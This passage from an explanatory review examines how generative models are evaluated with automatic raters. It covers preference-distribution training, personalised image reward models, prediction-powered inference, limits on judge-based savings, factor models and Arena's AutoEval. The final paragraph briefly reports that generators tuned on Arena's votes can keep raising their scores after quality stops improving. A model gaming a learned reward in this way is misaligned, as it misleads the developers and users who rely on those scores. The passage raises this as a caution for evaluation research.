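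Most of the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people. It played seven characters, including a safety advocate, an arts critic and an "everyday user" with four times the weight of the others. The main results therefore measure how well the trained models predict Gemini's imitation of a varied public. In the table, the error is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the share of ten votes, and consistency is how often the model gives the same verdict when the order of the answers is reversed.

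| Method | Error, Gemma | Error, Qwen | Consistency, Gemma | Consistency, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writes a probability | 0.126 | 0.182 | 73.0% | 49.6% |
| Untrained, reasons first | 0.107 | 0.157 | 80.9% | 64.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 | 79.6% | 64.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.114 | 83.8% | 82.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.089 | 89.3% | 90.1% |

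Reinforcement learning did best on both measures. Temperature scaling came close to it on Gemma's error, though it only rescales an untrained model's token probabilities by one constant. Even the best squared error, 0.076, is large, since its square root is about 28 percentage points. Random variation in ten votes adds at most 0.025 to the squared error, so the typical gap between the model's estimate and the underlying share is still at least 23 points.

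Li and colleagues also report calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often its verdicts are right, measured within groups of verdicts with similar confidence. Reinforcement learning reduced it from 0.185 to 0.102 for Qwen and from 0.118 to 0.088 for Gemma, though temperature scaling did slightly better for Gemma (0.083). But they counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority, so a model that correctly reported a 60/40 split on every pair would be right every time with only 60% confidence, giving a calibration error of 0.4. The squared error in the table is a better guide because a model can lower it by reporting the split accurately.

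The fall in position bias is large, but its cause is uncertain. The training data included every pair in both orders, which by itself discourages a model from favouring one position. The experiment has no comparison model trained on majority labels for the same swapped pairs, so it can't separate the effect of swapping from that of matching the distribution.

For a developer buying labels, the most useful result may be that labeling more pairs helped more than collecting more votes on each pair. Qwen did worse after reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each than after reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each.

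Only one test used human votes to check an estimated win rate. Over 900 prompts, people preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1, the later version, 43.4% of the time. The trained versions of Qwen came closer to this figure than the untrained ones, but the best estimate, 36.6%, was still about seven points too low. The two worst estimates, 59.5% and 74.0%, wrongly favored Gemma 1.0. A second human test, on the PandaLM dataset, scored the models against the majority vote of three annotators, so it couldn't show whether the models had correctly estimated how the votes were split.

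### When more than one answer is reasonable

A 60/40 split between outputs A and B can arise in different ways. In one population, 60% of people find only A acceptable and 40% find only B acceptable. In another, 30% accept only A, 20% accept only B, and half accept either but choose A 60% of the time when they have to pick. Both populations give A 60% of the votes. An auto-rater that answers "B" picks an output that 60% of people find unacceptable in the first population, but only 30% in the second.

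Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate and describe the votes with a formula:

$$\mathbf{o} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{E}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

The vector *θ* gives the shares of people who, after careful thought, would accept only A, only B or both. **E** holds the probabilities of careless mistakes, and **F** holds the probabilities that people who accept both will pick one answer or the other. The result, **o**, is the distribution of votes that a researcher sees. Many combinations of *θ* and **F** give the same votes, so a researcher can't tell from the votes alone how many people would accept both answers.

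This matters for choosing an auto-rater because people and models may choose different labels when they are unsure. If people call a borderline comment "not toxic" and a model calls it "toxic", this counts as a disagreement even though both would have accepted either label. Another model could match people's forced answers more often while misjudging the clear cases. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as toxicity raters on the Civil Comments dataset. The usual validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for indeterminacy.

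They propose asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable. On a yes/no question, a "maybe" option can serve the same purpose, provided that raters use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, and recovering opinions from those requires assumptions about **E** and **F**, which the formula treats as the same for everyone. If one group of raters tends to call doubtful comments toxic and another doesn't, this difference in habit will look like a difference in opinion. However, hurried raters who are asked for all reasonable answers may mark both and hide a real error by the model.

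### Adapting pictures to one person

A developer who knows that 60% of people prefer picture A to picture B still doesn't know which one to show the person who typed the prompt. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PASTA, an agent that tries to learn a user's taste over five turns.

The user starts with a prompt of at most 12 words. Gemini 1.5 Flash writes 25 variations of it in five categories, such as different lighting or a different setting, and PASTA selects four variations from different categories. Stable Diffusion XL makes four pictures from each. The user sees the 16 pictures in four columns, without the prompts, and chooses the column with the best picture. Gemini then writes new variations that take the user's choices into account.

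The training data came from more than 7,000 sessions completed by about 100 paid raters, in which the agent selected variations at random. After each session, the raters confirmed their choices and rated each turn's pictures as better than, worse than or about the same as the previous turn's.

The team used these choices and three public datasets to build simulated users. The user model contains a fixed number of types, each with its own way of scoring pictures, but nobody labels people by type. Training alternates between two steps, a method called expectation-maximisation. The first step estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type:

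$$P(k \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) = \frac{\eta_k \prod_t P(c_t \mid k)}{\sum_j \eta_j \prod_t P(c_t \mid j)}$$

Here *η*<sub>k</sub> is the share of users who belong to type *k*, and *c*<sub>t</sub> is the person's choice on turn *t*. Suppose there are two equally common types, and a person chooses a column that the first type would choose with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2. The probability that the person belongs to the first type is then 75%, and it rises to 90% after another such choice. The second step adjusts each type's scoring to fit the choices of the people who probably belong to it. Accuracy improved with more types and levelled off at around 16, with the model predicting about 70% of the raters' choices correctly.

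The simulated users then completed more than 30,000 sessions. To learn from all the recorded sessions, PASTA uses Gemma 2B, a small language model, to estimate how satisfied the user will be at the end. Two estimates matter: *q*(*h*, *P*) is the value of showing pictures from the set of prompts *P* after history *h*, and *v*(*h*) is the value of having reached that history. In simplified form, the loss for one turn is:

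$$\text{loss} = \left[q(h,P) - r - v(h')\right]^2 + w\left[q(h,P) - v(h)\right]^2$$

Here *h*′ is the history after the user's choice, and *r* is the reward, which is zero until the last turn. The first term passes the final satisfaction back to the earlier turns that led to it. In the second term, *w* is 0.7 if *q* is higher than *v* and 0.3 if it is lower, which pulls *v* towards the values of the better selections in the data. If two equally common selections were worth 4 and 8, *v* would settle at 6.8 instead of the average, 6. This method, implicit Q-learning, does not require estimating the value of selections that nobody tried.

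Even the rewards for the human sessions came from the user model. The team identified each rater's most probable type and used that type's score as the rater's satisfaction. The version of PASTA trained only on human sessions therefore learned from the raters' real choices, but with simulated satisfaction scores.

The team tested three versions on simulated users and on people. For the human test, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate each version so it could respond in real time. Raters again compared each turn's pictures with those from the turn before.

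| Sessions used in training | Average final score from simulated users | Ratings by people, against untrained Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 8.70 | Better |
| Simulated | 9.26 | Slightly worse |
| Both | 8.81 | Best of the three |

The version trained only on simulated sessions ranked first with simulated users and last with people. It had learned from the same user model that later scored it, so its high score with simulated users was another case of circular evaluation.

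Simulated users are still useful for some tests. A developer knows each simulated user's type and can check whether an agent discovers it within five turns. Simulation also lets the developer compare many agents over thousands of sessions at little cost. An agent that fails to satisfy even these predictable users probably isn't worth testing on people. But simulated users can't show that real people fall into the model's types. PASTA's simulated users also choose only by how much they like the pictures, so they don't show what happens when a person gets tired, favours the first column or changes their mind. The team needed human ratings to establish that combining simulated sessions with human ones helped.

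The human results have weaknesses too. The team couldn't assign raters to versions at random or run the versions at the same time, so differences between groups of raters may explain part of the result. In a separate comparison of final pictures, Nabati and colleagues report an "85% relative improvement" over untrained Gemini. If this means PASTA won 85% more comparisons than Gemini, it won about 65% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With FLUX.1, a generator PASTA hadn't trained with, the improvement was 20%, which on the same reading means it won about 55%.

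### Predicting one person's choices

PASTA learns about a user during the session, whereas a personalised preference model starts with examples of what a person liked before and predicts which new picture that person would choose. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduces one such model, PIGReward, and *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces another, PAMELA. The table shows how each model did with people whose choices or ratings were not in its training data.

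| | PIGReward | PAMELA |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from each new person | 5 to 15 rankings of four pictures | 15 rated pictures |
| New people | 75 | 27 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 84.9% | 66.3% |
| Best rater of average taste | 67.9% (UnifiedReward) | 64.3% (HPSv3) |

In PIGReward, one model explains in words each of the person's earlier choices. A second model uses these explanations to decide which criteria matter to that person, then scores two new pictures on each criterion. Both models learned from Pick-a-Pic and need no further training for a new user. GPT-4o scored only 64.2% when given the same examples of a person's choices, so having the examples wasn't enough.

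The 17-point lead over UnifiedReward is probably too large to be luck, but it comes from a very small test. Most scores on this benchmark are multiples of 1/53, which suggests it had 53 comparisons or a small multiple of that. With 53, PIGReward would have been right on 45 and UnifiedReward on 36. Lee and colleagues also removed sets of pictures that seemed unlikely to divide people, so knowing the individual's taste helps more here than it would on ordinary pictures. On two larger datasets, PIGReward led the best rater of average taste by less: 3.8 points on Pick-a-Pic and 5.6 on the PASTA sessions.

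PAMELA has much more data on each person in its training set. Fifteen people rated each of about 5,000 pictures from the newer generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and each person rated 365 pictures on average. The model combines the picture and prompt with information such as the person's age and gender, and learns a separate vector for each of the 156 people in its training set. For a new person, it averages the vectors of 15 pictures that person has rated, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. It computes the same kind of average for everyone in the training set, finds the five people whose averages are most similar to the new person's, and blends their learned vectors.

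The two-point lead over HPSv3 is weak evidence that this works for new people. PAMELA was trained on ratings of pictures by the same two generators and HPSv3 was not, which could explain the lead even if modelling individual taste didn't help. The team also tested PAMELA without the personal vectors on three datasets. Average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.2% for known people, as expected, but rose from 70.6% to 71.9% for new people, so borrowing the tastes of five similar people had slightly lowered accuracy for them.

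The choice of 15 examples also came from results on the test set. With the same five neighbours, PAMELA's accuracy was about 63.8% with five or ten examples, slightly below HPSv3's, and about 65.1% with 20 or 25. More examples should help the model, so the peak at 15 may be partly luck.

Maerten and colleagues then looked at pairs of pictures that people disagreed on. PAMELA predicted 61.4% of these preferences correctly for known people and 55.2% for new ones. The researchers compare this with 50% for guessing, which they argue is the best a rater of average taste can do. That is true only if equal numbers of people chose each picture. If nine of 15 people preferred the first picture, always choosing it would be right 60% of the time. The researchers don't report HPSv3's score on the same pairs, which would show how well a rater of average taste does.

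Some of the remaining errors may have little to do with taste. A person who rates one picture 61 and another 60 might reverse the order the next day. When the team left out pairs with similar ratings, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. A person's consistency limits how well any model can predict their choices, much as the human ceiling limits a general auto-rater. Measuring that consistency requires asking the same person to rate the same pictures again.

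The best evidence for personalisation comes from a study in which six people compared pictures without knowing how the team had made them. A language model had reworded 18 prompts to raise the pictures' scores from PAMELA, HPSv3 or Q-Align, which rates pictures without using the prompt.

| Pictures | Rating |
|---|---|
| Adapted with PAMELA to the viewer's taste | 1065 |
| Adapted with PAMELA to another participant's taste | 1038 |
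| From the original prompt | 1016 |
| Adapted with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Adapted with Q-Align | 922 |

The ratings use the same scale as Arena's, so the 49-point gain over the original means that people would choose a picture adapted to their own taste over the original about 57% of the time. They would choose it over a picture adapted to someone else's taste about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the 49-point gain also appeared in pictures adapted for another participant, so much of the improvement came from preferences the participants shared. All six participants had supplied ratings for PAMELA's training, and the model had a learned vector for each. A new user would get a blend of other people's vectors, and the study didn't test whether new users would like pictures adapted that way.

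## Correcting auto-ratings with a small human sample

When Li and colleagues compared auto-raters with human votes, even the best one underestimated a win rate by about seven points. A developer with only the auto-ratings couldn't have known the size or direction of that error. But if people judge just a random sample of the items, the developer can estimate the error by comparing the human and automatic ratings on that sample, then adjust the auto-rater's overall figure by the difference.

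### Adding back the difference

Suppose an auto-rater compares generators X and Y on 10,000 prompts and picks X on 58% of them. People and the auto-rater both judge the outputs for another 500 prompts, a random sample from the same source. The auto-rater picks X on 57% of these, and people pick X on 52%. The auto-rater overrates X by five points, so the corrected win rate is 58 − 5 = 53%.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The estimate is:

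$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j)$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts without human labels and *n* is the number with them. For each prompt, *f* is 1 if the auto-rater picks X, and *h* is 1 if people do. Any bias in the first term also appears in the second with the opposite sign, so the estimate is right on average however biased the auto-rater is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

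The variance of the estimate has one part for each term:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{h-f}^2}{n}$$

A yes/no verdict with a share *p* of yeses has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the auto-rater's verdicts have a variance of 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.244. The variance of the differences depends on how often people and the auto-rater disagree. If they agree on 80% of prompts, a five-point gap means that the auto-rater alone picks X on 12.5% of prompts and people alone pick it on 7.5%. The variance of the differences is then 0.20 − 0.05², or 0.1975.

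Dividing these by 10,000 and 500 and adding them gives a variance of 0.00042, or a standard error of 2.05 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would have a standard error of 2.23 points. The 95% interval is 53 ± 4.0 with the auto-rater and 52 ± 4.4 without it. The ratio of the two variances is 1.19, so without the 10,500 auto-ratings the developer would need about 595 human labels to get the same precision, which is 95 more.

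### Trusting the auto-rater less

The same estimate can be written as 52 + (58 − 57). In this form, the auto-rater only provides evidence that the labelled prompts happened to be slightly worse for X than the rest. The plain method raises the human figure by the full point. But the auto-rater makes mistakes, so a one-point difference in its verdicts corresponds on average to a smaller difference in human verdicts.

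Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the adjustment by a number *λ*:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the auto-rater, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. The best value, *λ*\*, minimizes the variance, and the developer can estimate it from the labelled sample. In the example, people and the auto-rater both pick X on 44.5% of prompts, compared with the 29.6% expected if their verdicts were unrelated. The difference, 0.149, is the covariance. Dividing it by 1.05 × 0.245 gives a *λ*\* of 0.58.

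The tuned estimate is 52.6%, with a margin of 3.5 points. The 500 human labels now give about the same precision as 760 human labels alone. The method also works for logistic regression, so a developer can use it to correct a Bradley-Terry leaderboard as well as a single win rate.

The next table shows what one human label is worth at other levels of agreement. It assumes that auto-ratings are unlimited and that people and the auto-rater each pick X half the time.

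| Item-level agreement | Plain method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 85% | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| 95% | 5.00 | 5.26 |

When an auto-rater agrees with people less than 75% of the time, the plain method is worse than using the human ratings alone. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 74.4% of the difficult pairs of generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2, so the plain method would gain nothing there, while the tuned method would gain about 30%.

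*The RAT* (2026) found a similar result for systems that look up documents to answer questions. It started with 200 human labels and added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which passed many answers that people had failed. The added verdicts did little to reduce the uncertainty, no matter how many there were.

### What the labelled sample has to cover

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how good the auto-rater is, but it does assume that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same source. If a developer has people label only short prompts because they are quicker to read, the five-point correction may be wrong for long ones, and labelling more short prompts won't help. The labels also must not have been used to develop the auto-rater. If a developer has already used the 500 labels to improve the rubric, the auto-rater will probably agree with them unusually well, and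 the correction will be too small.

A new generator causes the same problem. Suppose the auto-rater also picks a third generator, Z, over Y on 58% of prompts, and the developer saves money by reusing the correction for X. The corrected estimate is again 53%. But if Z makes vivid pictures that the auto-rater overrates by 12 points, people prefer Z only 46% of the time. The calculated interval would be no wider, because nothing in the data shows that the correction is out of date. Tuning X on the auto-rater's scores would make the old labels unreliable in the same way.

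One could try to transfer the auto-rater's error rates instead of the five-point difference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two such rates into its estimate. One is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, *t*, and the other is the share of real failures that it wrongly passes, *u*. In the simplest version, a judge that passes a share *w* of outputs implies a true share of:

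$$b = \frac{w - u}{t - u}$$

In the example, *t* is 0.856 and *u* is 0.260, which gives X a win rate of about 54%. The same *t* and *u* can apply to a generator with a very different win rate, for which a fixed five-point correction would make no sense.

The GenEval results from Kamath and colleagues show how well this might work. GenEval originally misjudged 17% of pictures, so *t* is about 0.83 and *u* about 0.17. The formula raises Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's score from 75.4 to 88.5, which removes most of the gap to the 93.1 that people gave it. But it also raises Bagel's score from 78.8 to 93.6, well above the 87.7 that people gave it. Bagel's false lead over Gemini grows from 3.4 points to 5.2, because the formula stretches all the scores by the same factor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* allows different rates for different groups of outputs, but people then have to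 label some outputs from each group.

### The limit on savings

More auto-ratings help only up to a point. If *ρ* is the correlation between the human and automatic verdicts, the tuned method with unlimited auto-ratings makes each human label worth:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

In the example, *ρ* is 0.60 and the limit is 1.56, so a million more auto-ratings would hardly improve on the developer's current 1.52. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can do better if the verdicts are yes or no, people label a random sample, and the method uses no information about the prompts themselves.

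Their main result is that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it is judging. Using the judge can then reduce the number of human labels the developer needs by at most half.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers accurately. In the best case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. Only half of its rejections are justified, *ρ*² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, each label is worth 1.25. If it misses all ten wrong answers, it has passed everything, so its verdicts contain no information despite 90% agreement.

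The result assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. When judging is easier, an auto-rater can reduce the number of human labels needed by more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, each human label could be as useful as up to four labels without the auto-rater. Developers may be able to build such an auto-rater for tasks where they have plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

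The condition also rarely applies to close contests between generators, although Dorner and colleagues include these in their general set-up. A generator's "score" in a contest is its win rate. If X wins 52% of the time and the judge's agreement is 80%, agreement is well above the score, so the theorem sets no limit, but the formula for *τ* still does. In an even contest, a human label combined with auto-ratings is worth more than two human labels alone once agreement passes about 85%. For leaderboards of similar generators, the possible reduction in human labels therefore depends more on item-level agreement than on whether the judge is a stronger model than the generators.

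In practice, the savings were modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated *τ* for GPT-4's verdicts on the six MT-Bench chatbots and found that it was below two for all of them, though close to two for some. This is about what GPT-4's 85% agreement with people would imply. On MMLU, *τ* was often much lower, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts always helped, but *τ* was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 or the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

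Dorner and colleagues show that a developer who skips the human labels because these savings are small can rank generators wrongly, even with a high-agreement judge. With 80% agreement, a judge could overrate one generator by 20 points and underrate another by 20, so without further assumptions only gaps above 40 points are reliable. Reliably ranking generators two points apart would require agreement above 99%. On yes/no questions, a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose several models are right wherever the judge is right. The best model is then the one that is right most often where the judge is wrong, but the judge marks those right answers as mistakes and ranks that model last.

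### Choosing what people label

Dorner and colleagues' limits assume that every item is equally likely to get a human label. A developer can sometimes do better by choosing which items people label. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to check that a new version of a model is no worse than the old one. If both versions give the same output for an item, the difference is zero, so people label only the items where the outputs differ. A judge can direct them to the differences that look most suspicious.

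The result is valid regardless of the judge's quality, provided that each item is chosen for labelling before its label is known, and that every item on which the two versions' outputs differ has at least some minimum chance of being chosen. A biased or outdated judge wastes labels on uninformative items but can't make a worse version pass more often than the stated error rate allows. The method saves more labels when the two versions' outputs match more often. An updated toxicity classifier may change its verdict on a few per cent of comments, while an updated image generator is likely to change nearly every picture.

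### Hidden factors for generators, prompts and raters

Prediction-powered inference works well for estimating a single average, but it needs human labels for every estimate it corrects. Five hundred labels spread over a thousand prompts leave at least half the prompts with none, so they can't show which prompts a generator handles well. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues shares information across prompts, generators and raters, but it requires stronger assumptions.

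Their model gives each generator *i*, as rater *k* would judge it on prompt *j*, a capability:

$$\Psi_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Theta_{ir}\, A_{jr}\, \Gamma_{kr}$$

The sum runs over a small number *R* of hidden factors, ten in the experiments. For each factor, Θ is the generator's skill, *A* is how much the prompt requires that skill, and Γ is how much the rater responds to it. The capabilities form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, indexed by generator, prompt and rater, with people counted as one more rater. The formula factorises this tensor into three ordinary tables.

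Suppose two factors happen to correspond to lettering and counting. The prompt asks for a road sign, so it needs 1.0 of lettering and 0.1 of counting. Real factors have no names, and one may mix several skills.

| | Lettering | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of generator X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Skill of generator Y | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weight for people | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Weight for the auto-rater | 0.5 | 2.0 |

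For people, X's capability is 0.9 × 1.0 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.84, and Y's is 0.72, so X leads by 1.12. For the auto-rater, X leads by only 0.22, because it gives lettering a quarter of the weight that people do. The model uses two or more cutoffs on a logistic curve to turn a lead into a probability for each verdict. With cutoffs at −0.5 and 0.5, the probability that people prefer X is 0.65, that they prefer Y is 0.17, and that they declare a tie is 0.18. Each rater has its own cutoffs, so a rater that often declares ties can share factors with one that never does. For single-item ratings, the model uses the capability itself instead of a lead, so it can combine scores with pairwise verdicts.

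The fitting has two stages. The first uses only the plentiful auto-ratings to estimate the factors of every generator, prompt and auto-rater. The second holds those estimates fixed and uses the human labels to estimate the weights and cutoffs for people. With ten factors and verdicts of win, loss or tie, the second stage estimates only twelve numbers, so a small human sample can be enough. An optional third stage uses the human labels to adjust all the factors. This can improve predictions when most prompts have several human labels, but it invalidates the method's usual confidence intervals.

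People's weights can only combine factors that the first stage found. If no auto-rater responded to misspelt signs, no factor would represent lettering, and the second stage could not use the human labels to give it any weight. The method therefore needs auto-raters that respond to different things. An auto-rater that is poor overall can still be useful if it responds to something the others miss.

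### Three tests of the method

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three existing sets of human judgements of pictures and text. Gecko's test set has about 1,000 prompts and 18,000 pairwise judgements of four image generators. BigGen Bench, which tests language models using a detailed rubric for each task, supplied 2,780 scores for answers by four models. The third set, from Arena, had nearly 5,000 votes on ten leading chatbots, with one vote per prompt.

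Earlier studies supplied the ratings from BigGen Bench's 15 auto-raters. The team created eight auto-raters for Gecko and 24 for the Arena votes by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite different instructions and personas, such as a fact-checker, a teacher and a copy editor. Because these 32 auto-raters all use the same model, they probably make many of the same mistakes.

The team split the human labels at random 30 times, each time fitting the method on one part and predicting the rest. The method predicted the held-out labels better than a model with one strength per generator, and usually better than a model with hidden factors but no auto-ratings. Auto-ratings are most useful when human labels are scarce. On Gecko, the model without auto-ratings also did well once it had enough human labels, because many people had judged each prompt.

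The method could rank generators within categories of prompts using 10% of the human labels, which is fewer than two labels per prompt on Gecko and fewer than one for every two prompts on BigGen Bench. On Gecko, Imagen did about as well as SDXL on prompts that combine several elements, but significantly worse on prompts that involve counting. Using all the labels narrowed the intervals and left the ranking roughly the same.

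These results come from favourable categories. The team picked ones whose prompts had similar hidden factors, so that one combined score could describe them all, and each had only about ten prompts. Landmarks (100 prompts) and numbers written in pictures (32 prompts) were no more uniform than random groups. The comparison with the full set of labels used the same statistical model, so it shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they match a separate count of human votes.

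Another test removed all the human labels for each generator in turn and predicted its average score or win rate from its auto-ratings. The predictions followed the real results closely on all three datasets. For most generators in the two pairwise datasets, the method also correctly predicted whether they would win more often than they lost. But two of the datasets had only four generators each, and none of the tests included a generator with a kind of fault that the others lacked. For such a generator, the weights from the other generators' labels could be badly wrong.

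Maia Polo and colleagues also used the Arena votes to ask where a cheap model could replace an expensive one. They estimate that Llama 3.3 70B is significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8% of prompts and ties with it on about 24%, and conclude that Llama could replace Gemini on 32% of prompts without loss. The 8% figure is reasonable if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The 24% figure counts every prompt where the confidence interval includes zero, which means only that no difference was detected. With fewer votes, the intervals would be wider and more prompts would count as ties.

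### What the intervals leave out

The width of a capability's confidence interval is proportional to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of human labels, so quadrupling the labels halves the width. For a leaderboard, the team widens all the intervals so that they all contain their true values at once about 95% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the factors from the first stage are exact, that a few factors can describe every combination of generator, prompt and rater, and that the logistic curve and cutoffs describe how raters turn capabilities into verdicts. The first assumption is reasonable only with a very large number of auto-ratings. If any of the three is wrong, more human labels will shrink the interval around the wrong value. Using fewer factors also narrows the intervals, because there are fewer weights to estimate, even if the model then fits people's preferences less well.

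For a category of ten prompts, prediction-powered inference would give a valid but very wide interval. The tensor method gives a narrow interval, which is valid only if the method's assumptions hold. A developer can check those assumptions by collecting extra human labels for one category and comparing the raw win rates with the ones the method predicted.

### Scores before anyone has voted

Arena faces the extreme version of this problem whenever a company releases a new model, because there are no human votes on it at all. Its answer, which it announced on 30 July 2026, is AutoEval, the system behind the provisional scores on its leaderboards. Arena describes four steps:

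1. Take real prompts and pairs of answers from the live site.
2. Replace one answer in each pair with the new model's answer to the same prompt.
3. Have a preference model, trained on millions of Arena votes, score both answers, and convert the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other.
4. Combine these votes with the human votes on all the other models and calculate the leaderboard in the usual way.

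The whole procedure takes less than an hour.

To test the system, Arena trained a preference model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored every model released later. The rank correlation between these scores and those from live votes was above 0.98. Splitting the data by date was sound because the preference model couldn't have learned from votes on the models it was scoring. Still, a correlation this high leaves room for errors that matter to the companies on the leaderboard. If it is Spearman's rho and there are 40 models, a correlation of 0.98 would allow a typical model to be ranked about two places too high or too low.

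Arena also tested whether AutoEval could pick the better of two models, using more than 40 models. AutoEval was right more than 90% of the time when the models' live scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. When the scores were within 5 points, even the live votes couldn't show which model was better. These are small differences, since a model with a 10-point lead on Arena's scale wins only 51.4% of comparisons.

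The 90% figure is hard to interpret, however, because it could cover every pair of models more than 10 points apart or only pairs between 10 and 15 points apart. If it covers every pair more than 10 points apart, all the errors must be in pairs 10 to 15 points apart, because there were none beyond that. Forty models make 780 pairs, and most are probably far apart. If 700 pairs were more than 10 points apart, and only 50 of those were within 15 points, AutoEval could guess at random on those 50 and still be right on 96% of the 700. If the figure covers only pairs 10 to 15 points apart, the result is much more impressive.

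Arena built AutoEval, chose the tests and published the results itself. An outside group with access to the preference model and the votes could check whether it is as accurate for image generators as for chatbots, or for models from small companies as for those from large ones. Arena says the preference model could become less accurate over time for several reasons, including changes in what voters like and smaller differences between the best models.

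AutoEval trains the preference model on human votes, but it has no labelled sample for the new model to measure a correction from. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead estimates the likely error from earlier models. It uses votes from one of Arena's preference models on 280,737 comparisons that people had also judged, covering 74 models. The gap between the automatic and human win rates can therefore be calculated for each earlier model.

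As a simplified example, suppose that for 95% of earlier models, the automatic win rate was between 4 points too low and 6 points too high. If a new model has an automatic win rate of 58%, its human win rate should lie between 52% and 62%. Collecting more automatic votes on the new model wouldn't narrow this range much, because the range mostly reflects how much the preference model's errors vary across the models it rates.

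This works only if the preference model misjudges the new model much as it misjudged the earlier ones. That probably isn't true of a generator that a developer has tuned on Arena's votes. Ban and colleagues found that such tuning can keep raising the score after quality has stopped improving. If AutoEval scored the generator with a similar preference model, the errors that the tuning had exploited could inflate its score. The gaps for earlier models wouldn't reveal the mistake, which would show up only when people voted.
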